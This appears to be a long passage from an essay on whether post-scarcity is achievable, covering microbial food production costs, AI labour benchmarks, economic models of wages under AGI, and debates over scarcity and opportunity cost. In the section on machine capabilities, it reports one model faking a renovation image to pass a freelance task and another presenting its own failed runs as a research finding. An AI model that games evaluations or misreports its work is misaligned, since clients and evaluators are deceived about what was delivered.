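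Making proteins with microbes has a long commercial record. Drug companies have sold insulin from microbes since the early 1980s, and most American cheesemakers use a microbial version of the calf-stomach enzyme that curdles milk. Microbes grow faster than animal cells, survive rough stirring and grow well in much bigger tanks.

Humbird fitted a curve to the prices of commercial proteins from microbes, from medicines to industrial enzymes:

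log₁₀(price in dollars per kilogram) = 4.90 − 0.861 × log₁₀(tonnes produced per year)

The curve gives about $200 per kilogram at 1,000 tonnes a year and about $4 at 100,000 tonnes. It exaggerates the effect of scale because the low-volume products are mostly injectable drugs that need extreme purity, while the high-volume ones include enzymes for washing powder.

The sugar that microbes eat also keeps costs up. It cost American factories about $0.26 per kilogram in Humbird's data. At a good yield of one kilogram of protein from five kilograms of sugar, the sugar alone would cost $1.30 per kilogram of protein. Soybean meal cost $0.33 per kilogram and was 48 per cent protein, so its protein cost about $0.70 per kilogram. The sugar also comes from maize or cane, which need farmland. Precision fermentation could compete with milk and eggs, which are expensive sources of protein, but it won't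 be cheaper than beans.

Regulators have been fairly permissive about food proteins made by microbes. The US Food and Drug Administration raised no objection to microbial whey in 2020, and Israel approved a microbial milk protein in 2023. The European Union requires special approval for new proteins like these, though its cheesemakers already use a microbial enzyme.

### Protein from hydrogen and carbon dioxide

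This method needs no sugar, so it comes closest to the advocates' idea of turning electricity into food. An electrolyser uses electricity, for example from solar panels, to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Certain bacteria get energy by recombining the two, and use it to build their cells from carbon dioxide, with ammonia supplying the nitrogen. The manufacturer then separates the bacteria from the liquid they grow in and dries them.

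The leading company is Finland's Solar Foods, which makes a flour called Solein. FoodBev Media's *Solar Foods receives positive EFSA scientific opinion for novel air protein ingredient* reports that the European Food Safety Authority judged it safe in the proposed uses. Solein is already sold in ice cream in Singapore and in a protein powder in the United States. In *Solar Foods receive EFSA positive opinion*, Agronomics, one of the company's investors, expects final EU approval to take another seven to nine months.

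Production is tiny. In 2024 Solar Foods opened its first factory, near Helsinki, which can make about 160 tonnes a year, enough to meet the protein needs of roughly 5,000 adults. It is probably the largest factory of its kind making food for people. The Finnish government's funding agency has promised €77.8 million towards a bigger one, according to FoodBev Media's *Solar Foods secures €77.8m public funding package to advance commercial-scale Solein production*. The company has not yet made its final investment decision.

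Making one kilogram of flour takes about 28 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 43 per kilogram of protein. The bacteria use about 0.44 kilograms of hydrogen to make one kilogram of dry cells, and an electrolyser needs around 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, so the hydrogen takes 23 kilowatt-hours. Capturing carbon dioxide, making ammonia, and stirring, cooling and drying add perhaps 5 more. This is an engineering estimate, and a working factory may well use more.

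Synthetic protein takes much less land than soya. An average solar farm, at two hectares per megawatt, generates about 700 megawatt-hours per hectare a year, enough to make 25 tonnes of flour containing 16 tonnes of protein. A hectare of soya yields about one tonne of protein. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently than conventional crops* (Leger, Matassa, Noor and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result, with more than ten times the protein per hectare of any staple crop. The panels can also stand in a desert, where soya won't grow.

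### The electricity needed to feed one adult

An adult weighing 70 kilograms needs about 58 grams of protein a day. The flour is about 65 per cent protein, so 90 grams would be enough, and making it takes 2.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Round-the-clock solar power costs 5 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in sunny places, so the electricity would cost 13 to 20 cents a day. Soybean meal with the same amount of protein would cost about 4 cents. Supplying everyone's protein this way would take about 7,500 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of current world electricity use.

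Supplying calories this way is much harder. An adult needs about 2,300 kilocalories a day, and the flour provides perhaps 3.7 per gram, so a day's food would weigh 620 grams and take 17 kilowatt-hours to make. That is more than the 12 kilowatt-hours a day that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allow for all of a person's basic needs. Feeding the whole world would take about 52,000 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice today's electricity use. The electricity would cost $0.90 to $1.40 per person per day, compared with 14 to 19 cents for enough wheat to live on.

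Eating 620 grams of bacteria a day would be unhealthy, because it would supply seven times the protein an adult needs and a lot of nucleic acid, which the body turns into uric acid, the cause of gout. A sensible process would make starch or fat instead. But 2,300 kilocalories of any food contain 2.7 kilowatt-hours of energy, so no process could use much less than that. Better technology could therefore cut electricity use by a factor of six at most, and the food would still cost about as much as wheat, not counting the cost of the factory.

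### What poor people pay for food now

UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) summarises an annual report by five United Nations agencies, including the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). It puts the cheapest healthy diet at $4.28 per person per day in 2025, up from $2.94 in 2017. These are purchasing-power dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. About 2.7 billion people could not afford this diet. The 2020 edition estimated that a diet with enough calories and little else cost only 79 cents a day at 2017 prices.

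Processing, transport and wholesale make up 70 to 75 per cent of what consumers pay for food. The farm's share is the other 25 to 30 per cent, or $1.07 to $1.28 of the $4.28 that a healthy diet costs. If synthetic food replaced farming entirely and cost nothing to produce, but was processed and distributed in the same way, a healthy diet would still cost about $3. Cheaper energy and driverless lorries might reduce the remaining cost, and advocates would have a better case if they discussed transport and cold storage more.

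The three technologies also cover only part of the food people buy. Animal products, fruit and vegetables account for nearly 70 per cent of the cost of a healthy diet, while starchy staples supply half the calories for about a sixth of the cost. Cheap microbial protein could be valuable as a replacement for some meat, milk and eggs, but it would not lower the price of fruit and vegetables.

Income matters more than any of this. A healthy diet costs $4.05 on average in low-income countries and $4.20 in high-income countries, yet 76 per cent of people in low-income countries cannot afford one, according to the World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* (2026). Another 750 million people in upper-middle-income and high-income countries cannot afford one either, according to Raja's *One-third of humanity priced out of healthy diets, warns report* (2026).

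The world does not lack calories. Farmers harvest nearly 3 billion tonnes of grain a year, which is about a kilogram per person per day, or some 3,400 kilocalories, although animals eat more than a third of it. UNICEF counts 645 million hungry people. If each were short 400 kilocalories a day, about one per cent of the grain harvest would fill the gap. Buying enough wheat to supply all their calories would cost roughly $33 billion to $44 billion a year at world prices. Delivering it would cost a lot more, especially in a war.

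Synthetic food could still matter a great deal to a desert country that fears a blockade, and it could free an enormous amount of farmland for forests. But people who can't afford wheat can't afford bacterial flour, which costs more. Some of the poorest people in the world are also farmers who sell part of their crop, and they would lose income if synthetic food ever became cheap enough to compete with it.

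## Measurements and economic models of automated work

Most of what people pay for food covers processing, transport and selling, and much of that cost is labour. Labour is also much of the cost of houses and hospitals. The argument for post-scarcity therefore depends heavily on its third step, in which machines supply the labour. Several tests now measure how much paid work machines can do, and economists have modelled what would happen to wages if machines could do all of it.

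### What machines can do in late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, comes closest to measuring paid work directly. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advert for a tree-care company. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

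In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its successor, more than sixteen times the October 2025 score, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Automated work is hard to judge. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. In one project GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a renovated bathroom, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show.

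The average project paid the freelancer $600, while Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, each acceptable result could therefore cost as much as $950. At 41.3 per cent and the same budget, it would cost at most about $360. A client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. A person would need 27 hours for such a task, while a model may finish much sooner but fails half the time.

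METR's method relies on longer tasks being harder for AI, which is roughly true of programming. But the Center for AI Safety found that in freelance work in general, the models did no worse on projects that took people longer. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they could finish digital art that takes people hours in minutes. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that AI can do three days of any office job.

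Epoch AI, a research group, tried models on work that its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a chart. In October the best models met 65 per cent of the criteria for employees, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of answers that 22 per cent of the runs produced none, and then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, also fell short of the employee standard in November, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

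A model can do 41 per cent of freelance projects and still fail every task in Epoch's test, because a freelance project comes with a brief and files, while an employee often has to work out what is wanted. However, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that work.

The evidence on physical work is thinner, and most jobs are at least partly physical. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. If such a robot handled 300 parts an hour, it would fail twelve times an hour, and someone would have to deal with each failure. General-purpose language models are less reliable at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*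 (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis described a test of several such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Kitchens, building sites and care homes are much less orderly than a production line or a simulation.

### Employment so far

These abilities have barely affected employment figures. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Yale's Budget Lab had found almost no effect on American employment, even in the most exposed occupations. Firms were hiring slightly fewer junior software developers than the earlier trend would suggest, but demand for senior ones had, if anything, grown. The share of Americans of prime working age with a job was higher than at any time except around 2000.

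One explanation is that a job is a bundle of tasks. If AI does nine of a worker's ten tasks, the worker can spend the whole day on the tenth and get through far more of it. The product becomes cheaper, and if customers then buy enough more of it, the firm hires people. This has worked for software so far, but it works badly for insulin, because diabetics don't buy much more when the price falls.

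Job counts and unemployment rates can also miss losses in pay. American telephone companies replaced their operators with automatic exchanges between about 1920 and 1940. Imas said most of the operators found other work, but at lower pay.

Trammell points out that a factory may look fully automated even though people built its machines and mined the metal. American computers and electronics are about as automated as any product, yet roughly half of their value still goes to workers if you count the whole supply chain. By this measure, nobody has yet completely automated anything. A free good made entirely by machines would need automated mines, lorries, power stations and repair crews as well as an automated factory.

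### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

In *We Won’t be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that all of this eventually happens and works out the consequences. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, assumes that engineers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means the knowledge of how to do any economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute (computing capacity). He also assumes that compute, which includes robots and the energy they use, is limited at any moment but keeps growing without end.

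People and compute can each do any task, and their contributions add up:

work done = hours of human work + compute ÷ α

Here α is the amount of compute that replaces one hour of human work on that task. It may be very large for therapy, where a machine might have to make up for not being human, but Restrepo assumes that it is always finite.

Restrepo then divides work by its effect on growth. Work is a **bottleneck** if keeping the amount of it fixed would eventually either stop output from growing or push its price up without limit. Growing food, generating energy and moving goods are likely examples. Work is **supplementary** if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays reasonable. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

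In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work. If people did all the lorry driving, a growing economy would run short of drivers, and their wages would rise until it became worthwhile to use compute for driving instead. People may keep doing supplementary work, because a shortage of it never becomes severe enough to justify using compute.

To see how automation affects wages, suppose an economy has 100 workers and needs only farming and driving. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts of farming and driving, so it is zero if either is missing. Once engineers know how to automate a task, one unit of compute can do as much of it as one worker. Each worker earns what one extra worker would add to output.

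- With no machines, 50 people farm and 50 drive. Output is 50 and the wage is 0.5.
- Machines learn to farm, and there are 10,000 units of compute. All 100 people now drive. Output rises to 1,000 and the wage to 5, because drivers are scarce and there is a great deal of food to move.
- Machines learn to drive as well. The 10,000 units of compute and 100 workers divide evenly between the two tasks. Output rises to 5,050 and the wage falls back to 0.5.

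Automating driving, the last step, makes the economy five times richer and cuts wages by nine-tenths. While only people could drive, each additional farm machine made drivers more valuable. Once machines can drive too, a worker adds only a little to a large stock of compute.

Restrepo proves the general version. When machines can do all the work, output settles down to

output = A × (Q + S)

where Q is the economy's compute, S is the amount of compute that would replace every worker, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. In the example, A is 0.5 and S is 100. Output is now linear in compute, so if compute grows by 20 per cent a year, output soon grows by almost 20 per cent a year too, even if the number of workers never changes. If AI also does the research, output grows faster still.

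### The wage formula and the labour share

In this economy an employer can either hire a person or buy the compute to do the same work, so competition sets the wage at the cost of the compute:

wage = A × (compute needed to replace the worker)

For someone who can do several tasks, the relevant amount is the one for the task where they save the most compute. People doing supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than this amount, because employers would switch to machines if their pay reached it.

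The formula is hard to turn into dollars. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ and rents for perhaps $3 an hour. A worker's time would then be worth between $3 and $3,000 an hour. The low figure might not cover rent in a rich city, and the high one is roughly ten times what an American surgeon earns. The chip's rental price would also change, probably jumping if one chip could do a skilled job and then falling as factories made more chips.

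The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and it has been around 60 per cent for a long time. In Restrepo's model it can be no larger than

S ÷ (Q + S)

If the world's compute equals the human equivalent, workers get at most half of all income. If compute is 1,000 times the human equivalent, they get at most 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Wages would be the same in both cases, but total income would be about 500 times larger in the second, and nearly all of it would go to the owners of the compute.

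The world is some way from either case. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, eight billion people perform 8 × 10²⁴, while all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ according to the 2023 estimate that Restrepo uses. Computing capacity would have to double thirteen times to match the human total, or twenty-three times if a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. Ten more doublings would take it to about 1,000 times the human total.

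### Would workers be better off?

More optimistically, Restrepo also shows that total wages in an AGI economy are at least as high as they were before anyone had compute, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In the proof, some workers hypothetically move to a zone without AI and produce things in the old way, earning their old wages. A competitive economy already puts workers where they add most, so they must add at least that much outside the zone.

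Workers can even gain. If replacing a driver in the example took four units of compute and replacing a farmer still took one, the final wage would be 1 instead of 0.5, because people could specialise in driving, the job that takes more compute to automate.

The proof is sound, but its comparison makes AGI look too good for workers because it measures wages against an economy with no compute, in which people do everything. Today's workers already benefit from a lot of partial automation, like the drivers in the example when their wage was 5. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in their published reply, *Discussion*, and call the gain to workers much less assured than Restrepo suggests. They cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson finding that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

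Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find a similar pattern in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, tasks differ in complexity and machines automate the simplest first. If there are always enough more complex tasks left for people, wages can rise indefinitely. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be and machines reach it, wages collapse. In one simulation, wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall sharply. Rising wages in the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

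How fast pay falls depends on what is in short supply. If engineers know how to automate everything but chips are scarce, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If chips are plentiful and know-how is scarce, a job can lose most of its pay as soon as someone works out how to automate it. Restrepo expects a mixture of the two.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

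Economists often reply to fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Under this principle, someone who is worse at every task can still be worth employing, because the better producer's time has other uses.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time it takes each of them to cook a meal, the machine could write five reports and the person only one. So the person should cook, and the machine should write as many reports as it can.

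Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model because compute is limited, so using it to cook means giving up something else. But the cost of using the machine also caps the wage. If a machine that cooks 20 meals an hour rents for $3 an hour, each meal costs 15 cents, and nobody will pay a person who cooks one meal an hour more than 15 cents an hour. An eight-hour day would bring in $1.20, while the cheapest healthy diet costs $4.28 a day, before housing. Horses kept a comparative advantage at some jobs after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

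Restrepo points out that comparative advantage does not reserve certain jobs for humans. When one trading partner is very large, it usually makes both goods and sets the price that the small partner accepts. In the example, the machines would write reports and also cook most of the meals.

Even the 15 cents is uncertain, because it assumes that employing a person has no costs besides the wage. Patel argued in the interview that companies may eventually design production for AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed that a person in that process could lower the speed or quality of everything else. If supervising the cook costs 20 cents an hour, nobody will hire the cook at any wage.

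Laws could keep some people employed even where AI can do their work, since courts and hospitals require licensed humans to take responsibility. Trammell expects such rules to fade once AI does the job better. Imas is more hopeful that customers will keep paying extra for a human, which depends on their preferences as well as on what machines can do.

### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

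Restrepo's reassuring result depends on compute and skill being the only scarce inputs, and the proof fails if land is scarce too. Workers in the zone without AI need land for fields and houses, but the owners of solar farms and data centres may want the same land and be able to pay more. Korinek and Suh find that scarce inputs in fixed supply may deepen the fall in wages.

Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that AGI could push wages too low to live on. AI could add the equivalent of billions of workers far faster than the world can add land, minerals and other inputs. Each worker, human or machine, would then have less to work with, so an extra worker would add less to output.

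How far wages fall depends on how much land and other fixed resources matter. In a standard model, these resources earn a constant share of national income. If machines increase the total workforce 1,000-fold and that share is 10 per cent, wages halve. If the share is 30 per cent, wages fall to an eighth of their old level and landowners' income rises 126-fold. These results assume that technology does not improve. In the 30 per cent case, wages would return to their old level if better technology also raised output eightfold from the same inputs.

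An eightfold gain is conceivable, since solar-powered bacteria produce about sixteen times as much protein per hectare as soya. Restrepo expects AGI to make land and energy more productive, and adds that wages and the returns to land, combined, would still rise. "We own these other factors just as we own labor," Restrepo writes. That is true of humanity as a whole, but a tenant in Lagos who owns labour and no land would be worse off.

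Energy could limit wages in the same way. An hour of an H100 costs $3 today, mostly because the chip is scarce. The chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, which costs about 5 cents an hour. If automated factories made chips plentiful, the price of compute would fall towards the cost of electricity and materials, and wages would fall with it.

If energy became the only real limit on production and one 0.7-kilowatt chip could replace a worker, the worker's pay would be worth 0.7 kilowatt-hours an hour, or 5.6 for an eight-hour day. A decent life takes about 12 kilowatt-hours a day, according to the low estimate by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues. A worker who could do the work of ten chips could live comfortably, but one who could do the work of only half a chip could not afford food. Future chips will do more with each kilowatt-hour, which would reduce the energy a worker's pay could buy.

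Wages in this scenario fall because compute gets cheaper. The prices of bread, housing and steel should fall more slowly than pay, because producing them also takes land and energy. Technologists often answer that prices will fall too, so a tiny wage will buy plenty, and this is likely for some goods.

Some of Thompson and colleagues' other criticisms make AGI look further off. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004 and by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–2013. A study of computer vision by their colleagues found that people would stay cheaper than machines at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The reply also cited ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI scored 16 per cent and the average person 62, as a sign of how much compute human-level ability might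 take. That evidence is now weaker, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute could replace an athlete, because the audience comes to see a human struggle. They show that this doesn't protect labour's share of income. Output could grow without limit as long as machines can do enough of the other work.

### Who owns the machines

Restrepo concludes that if wages fade, what people can have depends on what they own or what others give them. He mentions two remedies, a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, whose returns everyone shares.

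According to Imas, an economy without wages would collapse for lack of demand only if the rich wanted nothing more and also stopped investing, even though new data centres and factories were highly profitable. Both seem unlikely, which weakens the common objection that such an economy would fail because nobody could afford its products. Machines could keep producing goods for their owners and building more machines while other people went hungry, so mass poverty would not automatically force the owners to share.

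Cheap goods don't remove the problem either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one good that automation makes very cheap and another, such as well-placed land, in fixed supply. Once people have bought all they want of the cheap good, each person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of the money left over and their share of the scarce asset itself. If the weights are equal, someone with an average income and no land gets half as much use of the land as the average person. Song used AI tools for much of the algebra and says the proofs still need a final check by hand, but this result follows in a few lines from the assumption that people divide their remaining money between uses in fixed proportions.

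The model also includes a case in which land rents don't rise. If cheaper machine-made goods lead people to buy so many more that they spend more on them in total, they have less left to bid for land. Abundance could therefore make rents go up or down. The model's results come from simulated economies and have not been tested on real ones.

In their interview with Patel, Imas and Trammell compared several ways of spreading the income from machines. A negative income tax, which tops up anyone who earns below a certain level, and a basic income could both protect people from the day they became law. Imas worries about the politics of both, because workers today have some power through their ability to withhold labour, while people who live on government payments depend on whoever wins the next election.

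Imas is attracted to universal basic capital, which would give everyone shares in companies, because a shareholder's property rights are harder to cancel than a benefit. But shares take years to pay off, and somebody has to pick them. A fund might buy shares in Anthropic just before an unknown robotics company takes over its business.

Trammell suggested treating the tax and the handout as separate decisions. The government could raise money from a broad tax, for example on consumption, buy shares at the market price and distribute them. Trammell prefers this to seizing a single well-known company, which would be more likely to frighten off investors. Governments will need new taxes in any case, because in rich countries roughly half of their revenue comes from income tax and social contributions, mostly on wages.

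A land tax has the advantage that nobody can move land abroad, but Imas thinks it would raise too little, because a house lot gets most of its value from being near other people, which would matter less in an economy of machines. In Barnett's scenario, land rents soar. The two views differ partly because they concern different kinds of land. A flat near an office might lose value while sunny land with a grid connection became much more valuable.

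At a 5 per cent return, a person would need about $31,000 of shares to pay for a healthy diet, which costs $4.28 a day, or about $1,560 a year. Roughly half the world's adults own less than $10,000, much of it in their homes. Trammell expects returns to be far higher if machines can do most work, so that "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people". At a 20 per cent return, $7,800 of shares would pay for the same diet. People with no savings are most at risk, especially if AI becomes good enough to take their jobs but not productive enough to raise returns.

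Handing out shares once might not keep wealth widely spread. Some people would sell theirs to meet urgent needs, such as care for a sick child. Trammell argued that people who never tire of accumulating wealth save more than everyone else and would in the long run own most of it. In the past, such fortunes tended to shrink after the founder died, as heirs or a foundation spent the money. Longer lives or better-run trusts would make this less likely. Thompson and colleagues fear that the owners of AGI companies would also gain overwhelming political power and could use it to block redistribution.

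National schemes would also leave out most of the people who can't afford a healthy diet now. Nigeria could tax its own consumers and buy shares, but it doesn't own the chip factories or the leading AI companies, and it can't tax them. Trammell suggested that poor countries start investing now, through state-owned investment funds or by subsidising their citizens to buy shares. Imas added that much depends on whether AI turns out like electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, or like social media, where the platforms kept most of the profit. If freely available models stay a few months behind the best, an ordinary fund holding shares in thousands of companies would capture much of the gain. If a few private companies keep most of the gain, a Nigerian fund may not be able to buy shares in them.

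## The argument that abundance cannot abolish opportunity cost

Even if everyone owned a share of the machines, and electricity, food and robots became as cheap as advocates hope, many economists would still deny that scarcity had ended. Their argument depends on the definition of scarcity and hardly at all on how well the machines work. If they are right, no record of costs, however low, could show that an economy had moved beyond scarcity.

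### Robbins's definition of economics

The modern definition of economics comes from Lionel Robbins, a professor at the University of London. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of how people behave when they have many ends and only "scarce means which have alternative uses" to achieve them. He rejected the common view that economics studies material welfare, because economists explain a violinist's wages in the same way as a sewage worker's.

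The simplest case is a person living alone who wants both income and leisure. An hour spent digging potatoes is an hour without rest, which is the potatoes' opportunity cost. The objection to post-scarcity extends this to whole economies:

1. People want many different things, and want some of them more than others.
2. The means of getting those things, such as materials, other people's help and their own time, are limited.
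3. The same means can serve more than one purpose.
4. So using them for one purpose means giving up another.
5. So an economy will always need prices, and therefore money, to settle what to give up.

Robbins argues for the first four steps. Critics of moneyless economies often add the fifth as if it followed automatically.

Robbins also describes cases where the argument fails. Someone who wants only two things, and has ample time and means for both, gives up nothing. Manna from heaven may have been scarce, but people who could neither trade nor save it had no decision to make about it. In the second edition (1935), Robbins added the condition that some ends matter more than others, because otherwise a person could not choose, like the donkey between two equally attractive bundles of hay.

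Robbins allows that there might be creatures with so few wants that every good was free to them. In his account, scarcity is therefore an "almost ubiquitous" condition of human life that depends on what people want and what they have.

### Nove's definition of abundance

Alec Nove, a British specialist on the Soviet economy, made this argument against Marxists in a 1983 book about what kind of socialism was feasible. The World Socialist Movement's *Abundance is Feasible* quotes the main passage. In it, abundance means that people can have everything for free and "no reasonable person" wants more, or at least more of anything reproducible.

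Nove argues that if there were enough for everyone, nobody would have to choose between one use of a resource and another, so there would be no opportunity cost. Planning would become routine, economists would have almost nothing to do, and people would stop hoarding or stealing because they could take whatever they liked from the public stores.

A planner who assumes abundance assumes away the problem that planning is supposed to solve. Nove thought it "far-fetched" to expect abundance within fifty years, even with good luck in politics, geology and technology. Those fifty years end in 2033, and Musk expects money to stop mattering in 2036.

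Even this definition doesn't quite establish Nove's conclusion. It covers reproducible goods but not land, so a town with plenty of everything else would still have to choose between a factory and a playing field on the same site. It also leaves out the labour needed to make the goods. If filling the public stores takes everyone thirty hours a week, people give up leisure to do it, however satisfied they are with the goods. Abundance in Nove's sense would remove opportunity cost only if land were plentiful too and the work took no time that anyone wanted for something else.

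Some Marxists think Nove was attacking a position that Marx never held. In *socialist planning in capitalist firms*, a post to an economics mailing list, Engelskirchen (2010) points out that Marx expected wealth to flow "more abundantly", which is much weaker than expecting opportunity cost to vanish.

### Scarcity for any agent that has to choose

The Mises Institute, an American organisation that promotes free-market economics, published a stronger version of the objection in *The End of Scarcity* (2026). The essay argues that scarcity would remain even if machines took over all labour, hunger ended and a future civilisation captured all the energy of its star, because scarcity means that an agent cannot bring about everything it prefers at the same time.

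Opportunity cost applies to artificial minds as much as to people. A company with a fixed stock of chips must divide them between training larger models, safety research and serving customers. The star-powered civilisation would have to divide its energy between interstellar travel, rebuilding planets and running vast simulations. On this view, whenever people have overcome one form of scarcity, another has replaced it, as when information became plentiful and attention became scarce.

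The examples are persuasive, but they all involve agents with enormous ambitions. A retired couple who want a garden, good food and visits from their grandchildren might have enough time and means for all of it. To cover them, the essay must also claim that wants grow whenever the power to satisfy them grows. That is a claim about behaviour, and it can't be deduced from the fact that time moves forward. Robbins notes in the second edition that, strictly, what people can do with their time is scarce, rather than time itself.

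The Mises Institute's essay also defines scarcity so broadly that the word loses most of its force. Under its definition, someone who can't attend two free concerts on the same evening faces scarcity, and so does a parent choosing between food and medicine. Both give something up, but most advocates of post-scarcity want to spare the parent that choice and would accept the concert-goer's. Since the essay accepts that hunger may end, it concedes most of what they care about.

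### Abundance as enough for everyone's needs

The Socialist Party of Great Britain, a small party that has long campaigned for a world without money or wages, wrote the reply to Nove that the World Socialist Movement publishes. The party accepts that its case depends on abundance, but defines abundance as resources "sufficient to meet human needs". People would have free access to common stores, from which they would take whatever they decided they needed.

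The party agrees that land would still force choices, which people would have to settle democratically, but denies that other goods would. If there are enough resources to make all the shoes and chairs that people want, making more shoes doesn't mean making fewer chairs.

To show that resources are sufficient, the party quotes W. David Hopper, who argued in *Scientific American* in 1976 that social and political structures limit the world's food supply more than nature does. His claim has held up fairly well, since the world now grows far more grain than it would take to end hunger. The party's technical forecasts have done worse. It relied on the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who expected an efficient way of storing electricity by the late 1980s and fusion power in the 1990s.

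A deeper difficulty with the reply is that "needs" can mean two things. The world can probably meet people's needs as nutritionists and engineers estimate them, but under free access people would take what they themselves thought they needed, which may be a lot more. A world that could give each person the 15 square metres of living space in Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' low energy estimate might still run short if each person took the 45 or so that Germans have on average. The party needs evidence about how much people would take, and Hopper's evidence covers only what farmers could grow.

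### Mandel on free water in Scotland

The Belgian Marxist economist Ernest Mandel addresses this problem in *In Defence of Socialist Planning* (1986), starting from one of Nove's examples. Scottish towns have so much water that nobody needs to ration it by price. Nove admits that the water isn't costless, because people have to build and repair the reservoirs and pipes.

Mandel replies that the workers who provided the water could have built golf courses, power stations or missiles, so the water has an opportunity cost. People still take as much as they like without fighting over it. Free access to one good therefore doesn't require an end to scarcity in general.

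What makes this possible, according to Mandel, is that demand has stopped responding. Households with free water waste a little, but metering it and sending out bills would cost more than the waste. Economists would agree, and the reasoning can be put into numbers. Suppose water costs £1 per cubic metre to supply, and a household uses 100 cubic metres a year when it pays that price and 110 when water is free. The ten extra cubic metres cost £10 to supply. They are worth less than that to the household, since it wouldn't buy them at £1, and on average they might be worth 50p each. The loss to society is therefore about £5, or roughly

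½ × cost per unit × extra units used

If a meter and its bills cost £20 a year, free water leaves everyone better off.

Now suppose the same household buys 200 loaves a year at £1 and takes 300 when bread is free. The loss is about £50 a year, while collecting money at a till costs a few pence a loaf, so charging is cheaper than giving the bread away.

In these examples, the price is zero only for each additional unit. Most Scottish households pay for water through a yearly charge that doesn't depend on how much they use. If nobody paid a charge, engineers would still have to mend the pipes, and the country would go without whatever else they could have built. A zero price changes who bears the cost and how much people use. Mandel recognises this, and adds that Scotland's water would stop being plentiful if someone built fifty power stations there.

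### Making goods free one at a time

Mandel thinks other goods will follow water. People in rich countries already eat less bread and fewer potatoes than they once did, and their demand for clothes and shoes levels off. As each basic good reaches this point, society can hand it out free, until perhaps 60 or 75 per cent of consumer goods and services are free. Money would survive for a while among the less essential goods, where people have real choices to make, since nobody normally has to choose between bread and a seat on a jet.

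Mandel expects people to keep wanting things they can't have. Plenty of drivers would like a Rolls-Royce, but few are bitter about not owning one. Conflict over scarce food and land is savage, but conflict over scarce cigars is usually mild. This seems to be Mandel's best point, because it separates the social harm scarcity does from its mere existence.

Mandel's evidence is that people don't eat more bread as they get richer, but free distribution requires that they don't take much more when the price falls to zero. In the Soviet Union, where the state heavily subsidised bread, some people bought loaves to feed to their pigs. Bread is easy to store, resell or give to animals, and a surgical operation isn't, which is partly why free hospitals cause less waste than free bread might.

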